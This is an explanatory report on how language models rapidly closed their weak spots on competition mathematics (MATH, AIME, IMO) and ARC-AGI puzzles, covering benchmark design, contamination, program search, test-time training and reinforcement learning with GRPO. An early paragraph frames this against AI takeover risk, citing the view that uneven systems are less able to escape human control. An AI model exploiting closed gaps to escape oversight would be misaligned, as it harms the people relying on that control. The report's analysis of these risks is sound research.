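# The abrupt closing of AI weak spots in competition mathematics and abstract puzzles, and what it implies for the rest

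## The two tests and how language models are scored on them

Competition mathematics and ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles on coloured grids, are two tests that researchers use to measure how well artificial intelligence (AI) can reason. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did badly on both for years, and then their scores rose within months. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company's GPT-4o model solved on average 12% of the problems on the AIME, an exam for strong American school students, while its new model o1 solved 74%. On ARC-AGI, language models rose only from 0% with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that another OpenAI system, o3, reached 75.7% that December, and 87.5% when it could use about 172 times as much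 computation. By the end of 2025, language models had overcome most of their weakness on both tests.

AI systems still have weak spots elsewhere. Whether those could close as fast matters for the risk of AI takeover, a lasting loss of human control to AI systems, because people often cite a missing skill as protection, and that protection lasts only until AI systems gain the skill. For example, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that a very uneven system arguably carries a lower risk of escaping control, since it still depends on people to bridge its gaps.

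### Language models and benchmarks

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. Tokens are short words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. To write an answer, the program picks one of the likelier tokens, partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which in a large model are many billions of numbers. In pretraining, the first phase of training, an algorithm works through an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Any skill the model has at mathematics or puzzles after this phase is a by-product of learning to predict text.

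A model that must answer immediately can do little calculation. But each token it writes becomes part of the text it works from, so it can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, much as a student uses scratch paper. This does not always help. In 2021, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues found that their models did worse on the mathematics problems described below when they wrote out a solution first than when they answered directly. The training behind o1 taught a model to use long chains of thought effectively.

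A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. It measures ability only if the system has not been trained on the tasks. This is hard to ensure, because pretraining text comes largely from the web and may include the test questions and their answers. This problem, called contamination, can come from close variants of the test tasks as well as exact copies. The usual defence is a held-out set of test tasks that the benchmark's makers keep private.

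Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the top scores get so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates one system from another. MATH, a well-known set of competition problems, had saturated by September 2024, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for testing o1 on the harder AIME.

A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Since a model picks its tokens partly at random, it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers write pass@1 for the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts is. The 74% for o1 is a pass@1 figure. When OpenAI instead took the most common answer among 64 attempts, the same model scored 83%, and when a second program chose the attempt it rated highest out of 1,000, it scored 93%. Such computation, used while answering rather than in training, is called test-time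 compute. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) conclude that a score can no longer be attributed to a method alone, only to a method used with a given amount of computation.

### The mathematics tests

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems span seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. Each problem has a single final answer, which may be a number, a fraction or an expression. A program finds the model's marked final answer and compares it with the correct one, treating equivalent notations such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same.

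Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 of the problems and an hour to solve them without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors. Six people and 20 problems allow only a rough comparison, but the students clearly did much better than the best language model in the study, which solved 6.9% of the test set.

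The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is one of the contests from which MATH draws its hardest problems. It has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites students based on their scores in two easier contests, taking at least the top 2.5% of scorers in one and the top 5% in the other. Each correct answer earns one point, with no penalty for wrong ones. A random guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. With so few questions, each is worth almost seven percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two models on one exam means very little.

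The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the world championship in mathematics for school students. Contestants face six problems over two days, four and a half hours each day, and can earn up to seven points per problem, or 42 in all. Full marks require a complete proof, but graders give partial credit for partial progress. In a typical year only a few of the more than 600 contestants score 42, and in some years nobody does. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, the problems should be new and unused in any other competition, so each paper is in effect a held-out set until the day of the contest. MATH lacked this protection because many of its problems were already on a public website when the dataset came out.

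A computer can check an AIME answer, which is an integer, by comparing two numbers. This takes very little computation and no mathematician, so a developer can do it millions of times and use it in training as well as in testing. Grading a proof is harder because there is no answer key to compare it with. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common, and an error may be in any line. At the IMO, a team's own leaders and a group of coordinators from around the world, whom the host organisation provides, mark each script separately using a scheme the jury has approved, then meet to agree on the score. If they cannot agree, the dispute can ultimately go to the jury.

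The AIME grades only the final answer, so a model gets full marks even if it reaches the right number through a faulty argument or a pattern it noticed but never justified. The same solution would lose most of its marks at the IMO, which grades proofs. A high AIME score is therefore weaker evidence of mathematical reasoning than an equally high score on proofs.

### The ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It was later renamed ARC-AGI, for artificial general intelligence, and the original set is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from a harder second version (2025) and an interactive third version (2026). Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. A test of intelligence in this sense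 must be one that nobody can prepare for, so each ARC task follows its own rule.

A task consists of a few example pairs, typically three, and a test input. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that the task's hidden rule produces from it. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The test-taker must work out the rule from the examples and build the output for the test input, including its height and width. There is no partial credit. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts, and the current rules allow two.

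In the first pair of an invented example, the input is a black three-by-three grid with one red cell in the top left corner, and in the output the whole left column is red. In the second pair, the input is a black four-by-four grid with one blue cell in the top row, third from the left, and in the output the whole third column is blue. The test input is a black five-by-five grid with a green cell in the top left corner and a yellow one in the top right. Most people will see that the colour of a top cell fills the column below it, and will answer with a green column on the left and a yellow one on the right. The first pair alone also fits the rule "make three cells in the column red", but the second pair excludes it. Neither pair contains two coloured cells, so the test-taker has to extend the rule slightly. An answer scores zero if even one of its 25 cells is wrong.

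Solving such a puzzle requires some basic assumptions about the world, but no schooling or language. Chollet called these assumptions core knowledge: that objects hold together and persist when partly hidden, that some processes are directed at a goal, that one can count and compare small numbers, and that shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, or inside one another. Children typically acquire this knowledge before the age of four. Chollet wanted to give people and machines the same starting point, though he conceded that nobody knows exactly what innate human knowledge consists of, or whether ARC captures it.

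People see a coloured picture, while a language model usually gets rows of digits, one digit for each colour. The first input in the example above would read 2 0 0, then 0 0 0, then 0 0 0.

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks. The makers published 400 easier ones for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation, and held out 200. They never share 100 of these, which form the private set. The other 100 form a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models, which requires sending the tasks to the companies' servers and carries some risk of a leak. The o3 scores given above come from the semi-private set.

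Keeping test tasks secret does not prevent every form of contamination. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green and magenta cells while solving a task, although the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC. They inferred that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. Such exposure can raise a score without any leak if the public tasks resemble the hidden ones closely enough, but they could not determine how much it had done so.

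The human scores that ARC's makers usually cite come from two testers, who scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and between them solved every one. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reports a far larger study, in which 1,729 online workers each received a handful of the public tasks. On the evaluation tasks, the average worker succeeded 47.8% of the time on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. About a quarter of the participants in this part dropped out before finishing, and the three-attempt figure lies between 55.9% and 68.9% depending on how one counts the missing answers. Yet for 98.8% of the tasks, at least one of the ten or so people who tried the task solved it.

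Both results are sound, but they measure different things. Almost every task can be solved by some ordinary people, but a typical person fails many of them. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-1 can therefore mean anything from about 60% to 98%. o3's score of 75.7% is above the average online worker's and well below the two testers', though the three scores come from different sets of tasks.

### Weak spots, and what it means for one to close abruptly

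In this report, a weak spot is a kind of task on which AI does much worse than its other abilities, or those of ordinary people, would suggest. ARC was a weak spot because AI did much worse on it than people did. Competition mathematics is hard for most people too, but in 2021 it was a weak spot compared with the models' other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues remarked that large models could by then solve most existing text-based tasks.

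The general pattern is called jaggedness, meaning uneven ability across tasks that people find similarly hard. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner traces the word to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick. She gives an example from 2024, when models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions had trouble telling whether two lines crossed once or twice.

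Morris and colleagues turn jaggedness into a number. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Each z value is capped at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result cannot outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these capped values across tasks. A model with the same z value on every task has a J of zero, whether it is above or below people.

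Their worked example happens to use the AIME and ARC-AGI-1, and it compares two successive Google models.

| | AIME 2025 (z) | ARC-AGI-1 (z) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The index fell because the newer model gained far more on the puzzles, where the score rose from 41% to 75%, than on the exam, where there was little left to gain. The −1.02 cannot be read as a place in roughly the bottom 16% of people, as Morris and colleagues read it, because the σ they used for ARC, 22.8 points, comes from LeGris and colleagues, where it measures how much success rates vary between tasks, not between people. The fall in J still illustrates a weak spot filling in, but two tasks are too few to show that AI in general is becoming less jagged.

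From here on, a weak spot counts as closed when the best AI systems do at least as well on unfamiliar tasks as the people the benchmark compares them with. This definition concerns only scores. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) warns that most AI studies report accuracy on the assumption that it reflects the underlying ability. ARC scores only the finished grid, which a system can get right using a different rule from the one the puzzle's author intended.

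"Abrupt" describes how quickly a gap closes, not how large the gain is. On ARC-AGI-1, language models gained 5 points in four years and then about 70 points within 2024, which was both large and abrupt. The same 75 points spread evenly over ten years would have been as large a gain, but not an abrupt one. Speed is harder to measure than size because outsiders see only the models that companies choose to release or show. OpenAI's plots for o1 show AIME accuracy rising smoothly as the company put more computation into training, but outsiders saw it go from 12% to 74% on the day of the announcement.

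## 2019 to mid-2024: slow progress and what forecasters expected

In the five years before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, language models made little progress on ARC, and even GPT-4o solved only about 12% of the AIME. But scores on MATH rose much faster than professional forecasters had expected, so "years of slow progress" describes ARC and the AIME better than mathematics as a whole. Some researchers took the slow progress to mean that language models lacked something essential, while others thought nobody had yet used them well.

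### Chollet's case for testing how machines learn

Chollet built ARC because he thought AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing. They compared machines with people at particular skills, such as chess or video games, and he argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill alone reveals little about a machine's intelligence. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game, but programmers can write the skill into a machine that has learned nothing. By the time IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers had learned how to build a chess program, but little that applied to anything except similar board games.

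Developers can also obtain skill by adding training data. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores game situations and good moves for them. The program finds the stored situation most similar to the current one and copies its move. With enough stored situations, it could play any given video game well, but it would be useless at a game with different rules. He saw a related weakness in OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players below championship level found strategies that reliably beat it.

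His definition of intelligence, efficiency in acquiring new skills, corrects for both shortcuts. Schematically, each task adds to a system's intelligence in proportion to

(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when a task requires much that the system did not encounter in its earlier experience. If two systems become equally skilled at the same task, the one that started with less built-in knowledge and needed less practice counts as more intelligent.

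ARC's design applies this idea. Each task gives only a few examples, which limits experience, and assumes only core knowledge, which limits the value of anything else a developer might build in. Chollet also made the tasks by hand. If a program had generated them, developers could have worked out how it operated or used it to produce unlimited practice material.

In 2019 he wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to make meaningful progress on ARC. He suggested program synthesis instead, in which a computer searches for a short program that turns every example input into its output, then runs that program on the test input. He also offered a claim he called highly speculative, that a machine that matched people on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He conceded that ARC's 1,000 tasks might overlap enough for some unintelligent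 shortcut to work. He planned public competitions partly to find out, since he expected contestants to discover any shortcut quickly.

### Searching for programs by brute force

The first competition took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. It drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third version of the test. The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, used no machine learning. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, explain how his program worked.

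Wind wrote 42 grid operations by hand, such as cropping a grid, filling the inside of a shape or erasing a colour. Some came in several variants, such as one per colour, which made 142 in all. The program applied every operation to all of a task's input grids at once, including the test input, then repeated this on the results, up to four operations deep. There are about 400 million (142⁴) sequences of four operations, but many produce the same grids. For example, turning a grid by 180 degrees twice gives back the original. The program stored each distinct result only once, which left at most about ten million per task.

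Next, the program looked for a sequence that turned every example input into the correct output. It had run that sequence on the test input too, so it already had an answer. If no sequence fitted exactly, it overlaid several partial results that together came close to the example outputs. It then ranked the candidates by simplicity and submitted the top three.

In the column puzzle from the previous section, an operation that extends each coloured cell downwards would give the answer in one step. Without that operation, the program could succeed only if some combination of the others had the same effect. It could therefore solve only tasks that could be solved by combining operations from the library Wind had written. It solved 20.6% of the private tasks.

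*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which introduced a related set of puzzles, doubted that such a search would approach human performance, even with far more operations. By the start of the 2024 competition, the best score on the private tasks had reached only 33%. Yet ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) states that brute force can solve 50% or more of ARC-AGI-1 by trying over 100 million programs per task. That weakens ARC-AGI-1 as a test of intelligence in Chollet's sense, since perhaps half of it requires no learning.

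### Language models that write programs

Language models did worse than this simple search. A 30-by-30 grid with ten colours can be filled in 10⁹⁰⁰ ways, only one of which is correct, and a model that answers directly has to get every cell right without first testing its rule on the examples. GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 still scored close to 0% in 2023, and GPT-4o later scored 5%.

Those three models are all from OpenAI, and their scores understate what the best language models could do by mid-2024. On the same semi-private tasks, ARC Prize measured 14% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.5% for Google's Gemini 1.5. Even 14% was below Wind's result from four years earlier, though Wind's result was on a different hidden set. But Bober-Irizar and Banerjee had found that language models and hand-built search tended to solve different tasks, which suggested that combining them might work better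 than using either alone.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, tried one such combination in June 2024. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes how he had the model reason about each puzzle's rule and then write a Python program to carry it out, instead of writing the grid directly. His prompt, about 30,000 tokens long, showed each grid as an image and in several text forms, and included worked examples of careful reasoning that he had written.

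Greenblatt collected about 5,000 programs per task and ran them on the example pairs. He picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o what each had produced, and collected about 3,000 corrected versions. He then took all the programs that reproduced every example and submitted their three most common answers for the test input.

This method solved 50% of 100 randomly chosen public evaluation tasks with three attempts per task, and 48% with two. With only 100 tasks, the standard error is about five percentage points. A version with about 2,000 programs per task scored 43% on the semi-private set, so GPT-4o had probably not just memorised public answers.

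Accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each doubling of the number of programs. For k programs per task and a constant c, that is roughly

accuracy (%) = c + 3 log₂ k

A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so it would add about 30 points. The correction step raised the score from 37% to 50%, a large gain for its share of the computation. Reaching 50% without it would have taken around 100,000 programs per task. Greenblatt guessed that a typical online worker would score 70%, and estimated that matching this would take about two million programs per task. His runs already used over a thousand times as much computation per task as earlier entries.

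Better guidance could reduce the number of programs needed. Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a method from later in 2024 that needed at most 500 per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a first batch of programs, then wrote better ones over several rounds, using prompts that included the best earlier programs.

GPT-4o's score on the semi-private tasks thus rose from 5% to 43% with no change to its parameters. This is an example of elicitation, bringing out an ability that a model has but does not reliably show. The result also bears on Chollet's view that language models are frozen after training and learn nothing while they answer. Greenblatt argued that scoring 50% on ARC requires at least a little learning on each puzzle. Selecting the best of several thousand programs could not replace that learning, because that many random Python programs would almost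 never include a correct one. He concluded that the model must have learned something from the examples in its prompt, though he thought it learned much less competently than people do.

ARC Prize objected to this kind of trial and error, arguing that a system that needs 100 guesses only looks intelligent. People solving ARC tasks consider a handful of possible rules, not thousands. Greenblatt's argument shows that the model learned something, but not that it learned efficiently, which Chollet's definition requires.

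### Training on each puzzle

The other advance of 2024, test-time training, does change the model's parameters, separately for each puzzle. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes one version in detail.

Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs. The method hides the output of one pair and has the model predict it from the other two pairs. Doing this with each pair in turn yields three practice puzzles with known answers. Reordering the examples, rotating or flipping the grids and swapping the colours expands these to as many as 250. The method then briefly trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters used only for this puzzle, on the practice puzzles. The model answers several rotated and flipped versions of the real puzzle, and the method turns the answers back to the original orientation and submits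 the two most common.

Akyürek and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on artificial puzzles in the style of ARC. Test-time training then raised its score on the 400 public evaluation tasks from 18.3% to 47.1%. Another team's model reached 53.0% with the same method. Adding that team's program search raised the score to 61.9%, about level with the average online worker's 60.2%.

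But the combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private tasks. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that these tasks may differ more from the training material than the public ones do. They had also tuned their method on 80 of the public tasks, and Llama 3's pretraining data may have included some public tasks.

Part of the gain came from human insight. When the team left out the rotated, flipped and recoloured copies, a smaller model solved 55% fewer tasks. Those copies help because an ARC rule usually still works after such a change. In Chollet's terms, the researchers had supplied prior knowledge and practice material as well as a better way to learn.

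The winning team in the ARC Prize 2024 competition, which Chollet organised with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, also used test-time training. The competition drew 1,430 teams. Each entry had 12 hours to solve the 100 private tasks on a single graphics processor without internet access, which ruled out models such as GPT-4o. The ARChitects won with 53.5%. MindsAI scored 55.5% but could not claim a prize because it did not publish its code. Nobody reached the 85% required for the grand prize.

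| Method | Year | Score on hidden tasks | Score on public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind's program search | 2020 | 20.6% (private) | – |
| GPT-4o, direct answers | 2024 | 5% (semi-private) | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct answers | 2024 | 14% (semi-private) | 21% |
| Greenblatt's programs from GPT-4o | 2024 | 43% (semi-private, about 2,000 programs per task) | 50% (100 tasks, about 8,000 programs per task) |
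| Akyürek and colleagues, with program search | 2024 | 47.5% (semi-private) | 61.9% |
| The ARChitects, test-time training | 2024 | 53.5% (private) | – |

In every row with two scores, the public one is higher, so comparing a public score with a hidden one exaggerates progress. But hidden scores on ARC-AGI-1 had also risen before o3 arrived in December 2024. ARC Prize reports that by then a large combination of competition entries could solve 81% of the private tasks. The weak spot closed abruptly for language models that answer directly, but less abruptly for AI as a whole.

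Features of the test also helped. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, point out that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two reasoning steps and that similar kinds of transformation recur. Chollet had worried in 2019 about this kind of overlap.

### Faster progress in mathematics

MATH looked just as hard at first. When Hendrycks and colleagues released it in 2021, they found that larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. They calculated that if that trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, far more than anyone could build.

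Google's Minerva passed that mark in June 2022 with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they continued training an existing language model, PaLM, on scientific papers and web pages rich in mathematics, taking care to keep the formulas that ordinary processing of web text often destroys. Minerva wrote out its solutions step by step and solved 33.6% of the MATH test problems with one attempt each. When the researchers sampled many solutions per problem and took the most common final answer, the score rose to 50.3%. Voting helps because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach many different answers.

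The trend in the 2021 paper came from models that differed only in size, with training data and method held roughly constant. Minerva changed all three, so the extrapolation failed.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, solved about 42% of MATH problems. OpenAI had added problems from the MATH training set to the model's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In May 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reported 78% on a sample of 500 MATH problems. They trained a second model on human judgements of whether each step in a solution was correct, then used it to choose the best of 1,860 attempts per problem. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, in May 2024, it reported a score of about 77% with a single attempt per problem. In September, when comparing GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI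 gave its score as only about 60%.

GPT-4o solved well over half of MATH but only about one AIME problem in eight. AIME problems are harder on average and usually require a longer chain of correct steps. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of getting every step right is 59% for a five-step solution but only 12% for a twenty-step one. Real solutions are less regular, but the calculation shows how a model can do well on one test and badly on a harder one without lacking any particular piece of mathematical knowledge. Contamination may also have raised the MATH scores.

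More specialised systems did better on the hardest problems. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* that two of its systems had together solved four of that year's six IMO problems, scoring 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

The first system, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million mathematics problems into Lean. AlphaProof practised by trying to prove or disprove them, and DeepMind trained it further on the proofs that passed the check. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. The second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem using a language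 model that proposed extra points and lines to draw and a program that worked out their logical consequences. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

The comparison with human medallists is loose because experts translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants have nine hours for the whole paper. Still, the result showed that AI could find olympiad-level proofs when a computer could check each attempt, at a time when GPT-4o was getting most AIME problems wrong.

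### What forecasters expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who had helped to create MATH, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks. Their central forecast for the best MATH score was 12.7% in June 2022 and about 52% in June 2025. Steinhardt wrote at the time that he found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) he reported that Minerva had reached 50.3% on 30 June 2022, close to the score forecast for three years later. But the forecasters overestimated progress in making image classifiers resist deliberate manipulation.

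Predictions about the IMO were also too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. The participants included superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and experts on AI and other subjects. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning IMO gold by the end of 2025, and their median date for the event was 2035. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance, and their median date was 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

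The institute reviewed the tournament's accuracy later that year. Across four questions about AI progress, including MATH and the IMO, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The same advances in language models affected all four questions, so these results are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent errors would be.

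The IMO had also become a test case in a dispute between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their work on AI risk. Christiano expected AI abilities to improve fairly steadily, with weak versions of a valuable ability appearing well before strong ones. He therefore saw the gap between the theorem-proving systems of the time and a gold medal as good evidence that gold would not come soon. Yudkowsky expected more erratic progress and gave that gap less weight. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the probability that AI would win gold by 2025 at less than 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as more than 16%.

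Both Christiano and Yudkowsky thought AI was unlikely to win gold by 2025, and the medal that year supports Yudkowsky's position only modestly. If Christiano's probability was exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's exactly 16%, the medal is one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, because he considered it twice as likely. A failure would have been even weaker evidence for Christiano, because his 92% probability of failure was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

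Greenblatt published forecasts for ARC in June 2024. He gave a 70% chance that three excellent engineers with a year, $10 million of computation and the ability to retrain GPT-4o could beat a typical online worker on the public evaluation tasks, at under $100 per puzzle. He gave a 35% chance that they could score 85% under the same conditions. He also gave an 80% chance that the next generation of models would substantially improve performance on ARC. The first two forecasts can't be scored properly because their conditions were never met exactly, but the advance predicted in the third came with o3 six months later.

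Chollet and Greenblatt explained the language models' low scores differently. Chollet held that ARC was special only in resisting memorisation, and that low scores therefore showed a basic inability to deal with novelty. Greenblatt blamed much of the failure on more ordinary defects, such as GPT-4o's frequent misreading of colours in larger grids and its simple programming errors. He expected further scaling, together with better tools and prompts, to overcome these problems, but accepted that the model was also much worse at reasoning than a clever person.

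According to Greenblatt, Knoop opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, because he did not think language models would keep improving with scale. Greenblatt warned that mistaken predictions of this sort could lead people to underestimate the dangers of future systems. But he considered ARC a poor guide to those dangers, because intensive elicitation could raise its scores without a matching gain on realistic work. He preferred tests of whether AI could do the job of a research scientist or engineer.

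## September 2024 to January 2025: reasoning training and the jump in competition mathematics

In mid-2024 GPT-4o still got most AIME problems wrong. By December OpenAI had announced a model that missed only about one in thirty. Earlier language models had learned mathematics mostly by imitating text. The new models were trained on problems with known answers, using an algorithm that made them more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that had led to correct answers. They also used far more computation on each problem.

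### Rewarding correct answers

Imitation training raises the probability of the exact token that comes next in an example. *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a September 2024 explainer from Understanding AI, points out that if the example reads "2+2=4", the algorithm treats "two and two make four" as no better than "2+2=5", so much of the training goes toward matching style.

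Imitation also gives a model little practice at recovering from mistakes. The explainer describes how Stéphane Ross, a graduate student, tried in 2009 to train a program to play a racing game by copying him. Ross kept his car near the middle of the track, so the program had no examples of how to get back there. Its small errors grew until it drove off the road. A model that has learned only from polished solutions has the same problem when it makes a mistake early in a long chain of thought.

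Reinforcement learning judges the whole attempt by its result. A chain of thought that goes wrong, corrects itself and reaches the right answer earns the same reward as a flawless one. In the version that developers had mostly used for chatbots, a second model, trained on people's preferences, scored each answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models, replaced that second model with a fixed check and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One round on a mathematics problem goes as follows:

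1. The model writes several attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The program ignores the reasoning.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that the tokens in successful attempts become more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.
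4. The updated model goes on to other problems, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

Nobody labels which steps were good. A successful attempt may contain a useless detour or even an error, and the algorithm reinforces that too. But over many attempts, helpful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, so training makes them more common.

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes reaches a right answer, because otherwise the model gets no reward. Developers therefore begin with imitation and use reinforcement learning once the model can solve some of the problems.

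### How GRPO compares attempts

The algorithm also has to decide how strongly to reinforce each attempt. A correct answer to a problem that the model always solves deserves little weight, while a rare success on a hard problem deserves a lot. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates how well the model should be doing with a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper alternative called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

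A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. The algorithm applies this one number to every token in the attempt.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm therefore pushes each success up three times as hard as it pushes each failure down. The advantage of a correct attempt would be +2.65 if it were the only one, but only +0.38 if seven were correct.

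When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator to make the result zero, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that discards such groups.

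This determines which problems a model can learn from. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With 16 attempts, that chance is about 1.6% for a problem the model solves once in a thousand tries, 15% for one it solves once in a hundred, and 81% for one it solves once in ten. Training can therefore use very few groups of attempts at the first problem, but most groups at the last. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on harder ones, the harder problems start to produce useful groups too. Steady training could therefore cause a fairly sudden rise in scores.

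GRPO includes two safeguards against changing the model too much. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. The algorithm maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, for example, a token in a successful attempt that started with a probability of 10% brings no further benefit once it reaches 12%. The other safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Researchers later loosened it. DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* but only 0.001 in its first reasoning model, and both *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* dropped it so that models could explore more.

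GRPO's main benefit was to make training cheaper. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on MATH, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

### Spending more computation on each answer

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. *Understanding AI* gives the example of seating 15 wedding guests at five tables when many of them refuse to sit with certain others. GPT-4o filled the first three tables but was left with guests who could not sit together, so its final plan broke the rules. o1 tried and revised seating plans for 35 seconds and found one that worked. In another test, the models had to keep count of marbles as people moved them between jars. GPT-4o could track about 50 moves but not 70, while the first public o1 models could track up to 200 and made many mistakes at 250.

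Majority voting, the method that raised Minerva's score in 2022, works even when most attempts are wrong, as long as the correct answer appears more often than any single wrong one. If a model is right 30% of the time and no wrong answer turns up more than 10% of the time, a vote among 64 attempts will almost always pick the correct answer. But if the model is right 10% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, the vote will almost always pick that wrong answer. Voting makes a model more reliable on problems where its most common answer is correct, and can make it worse on the others.

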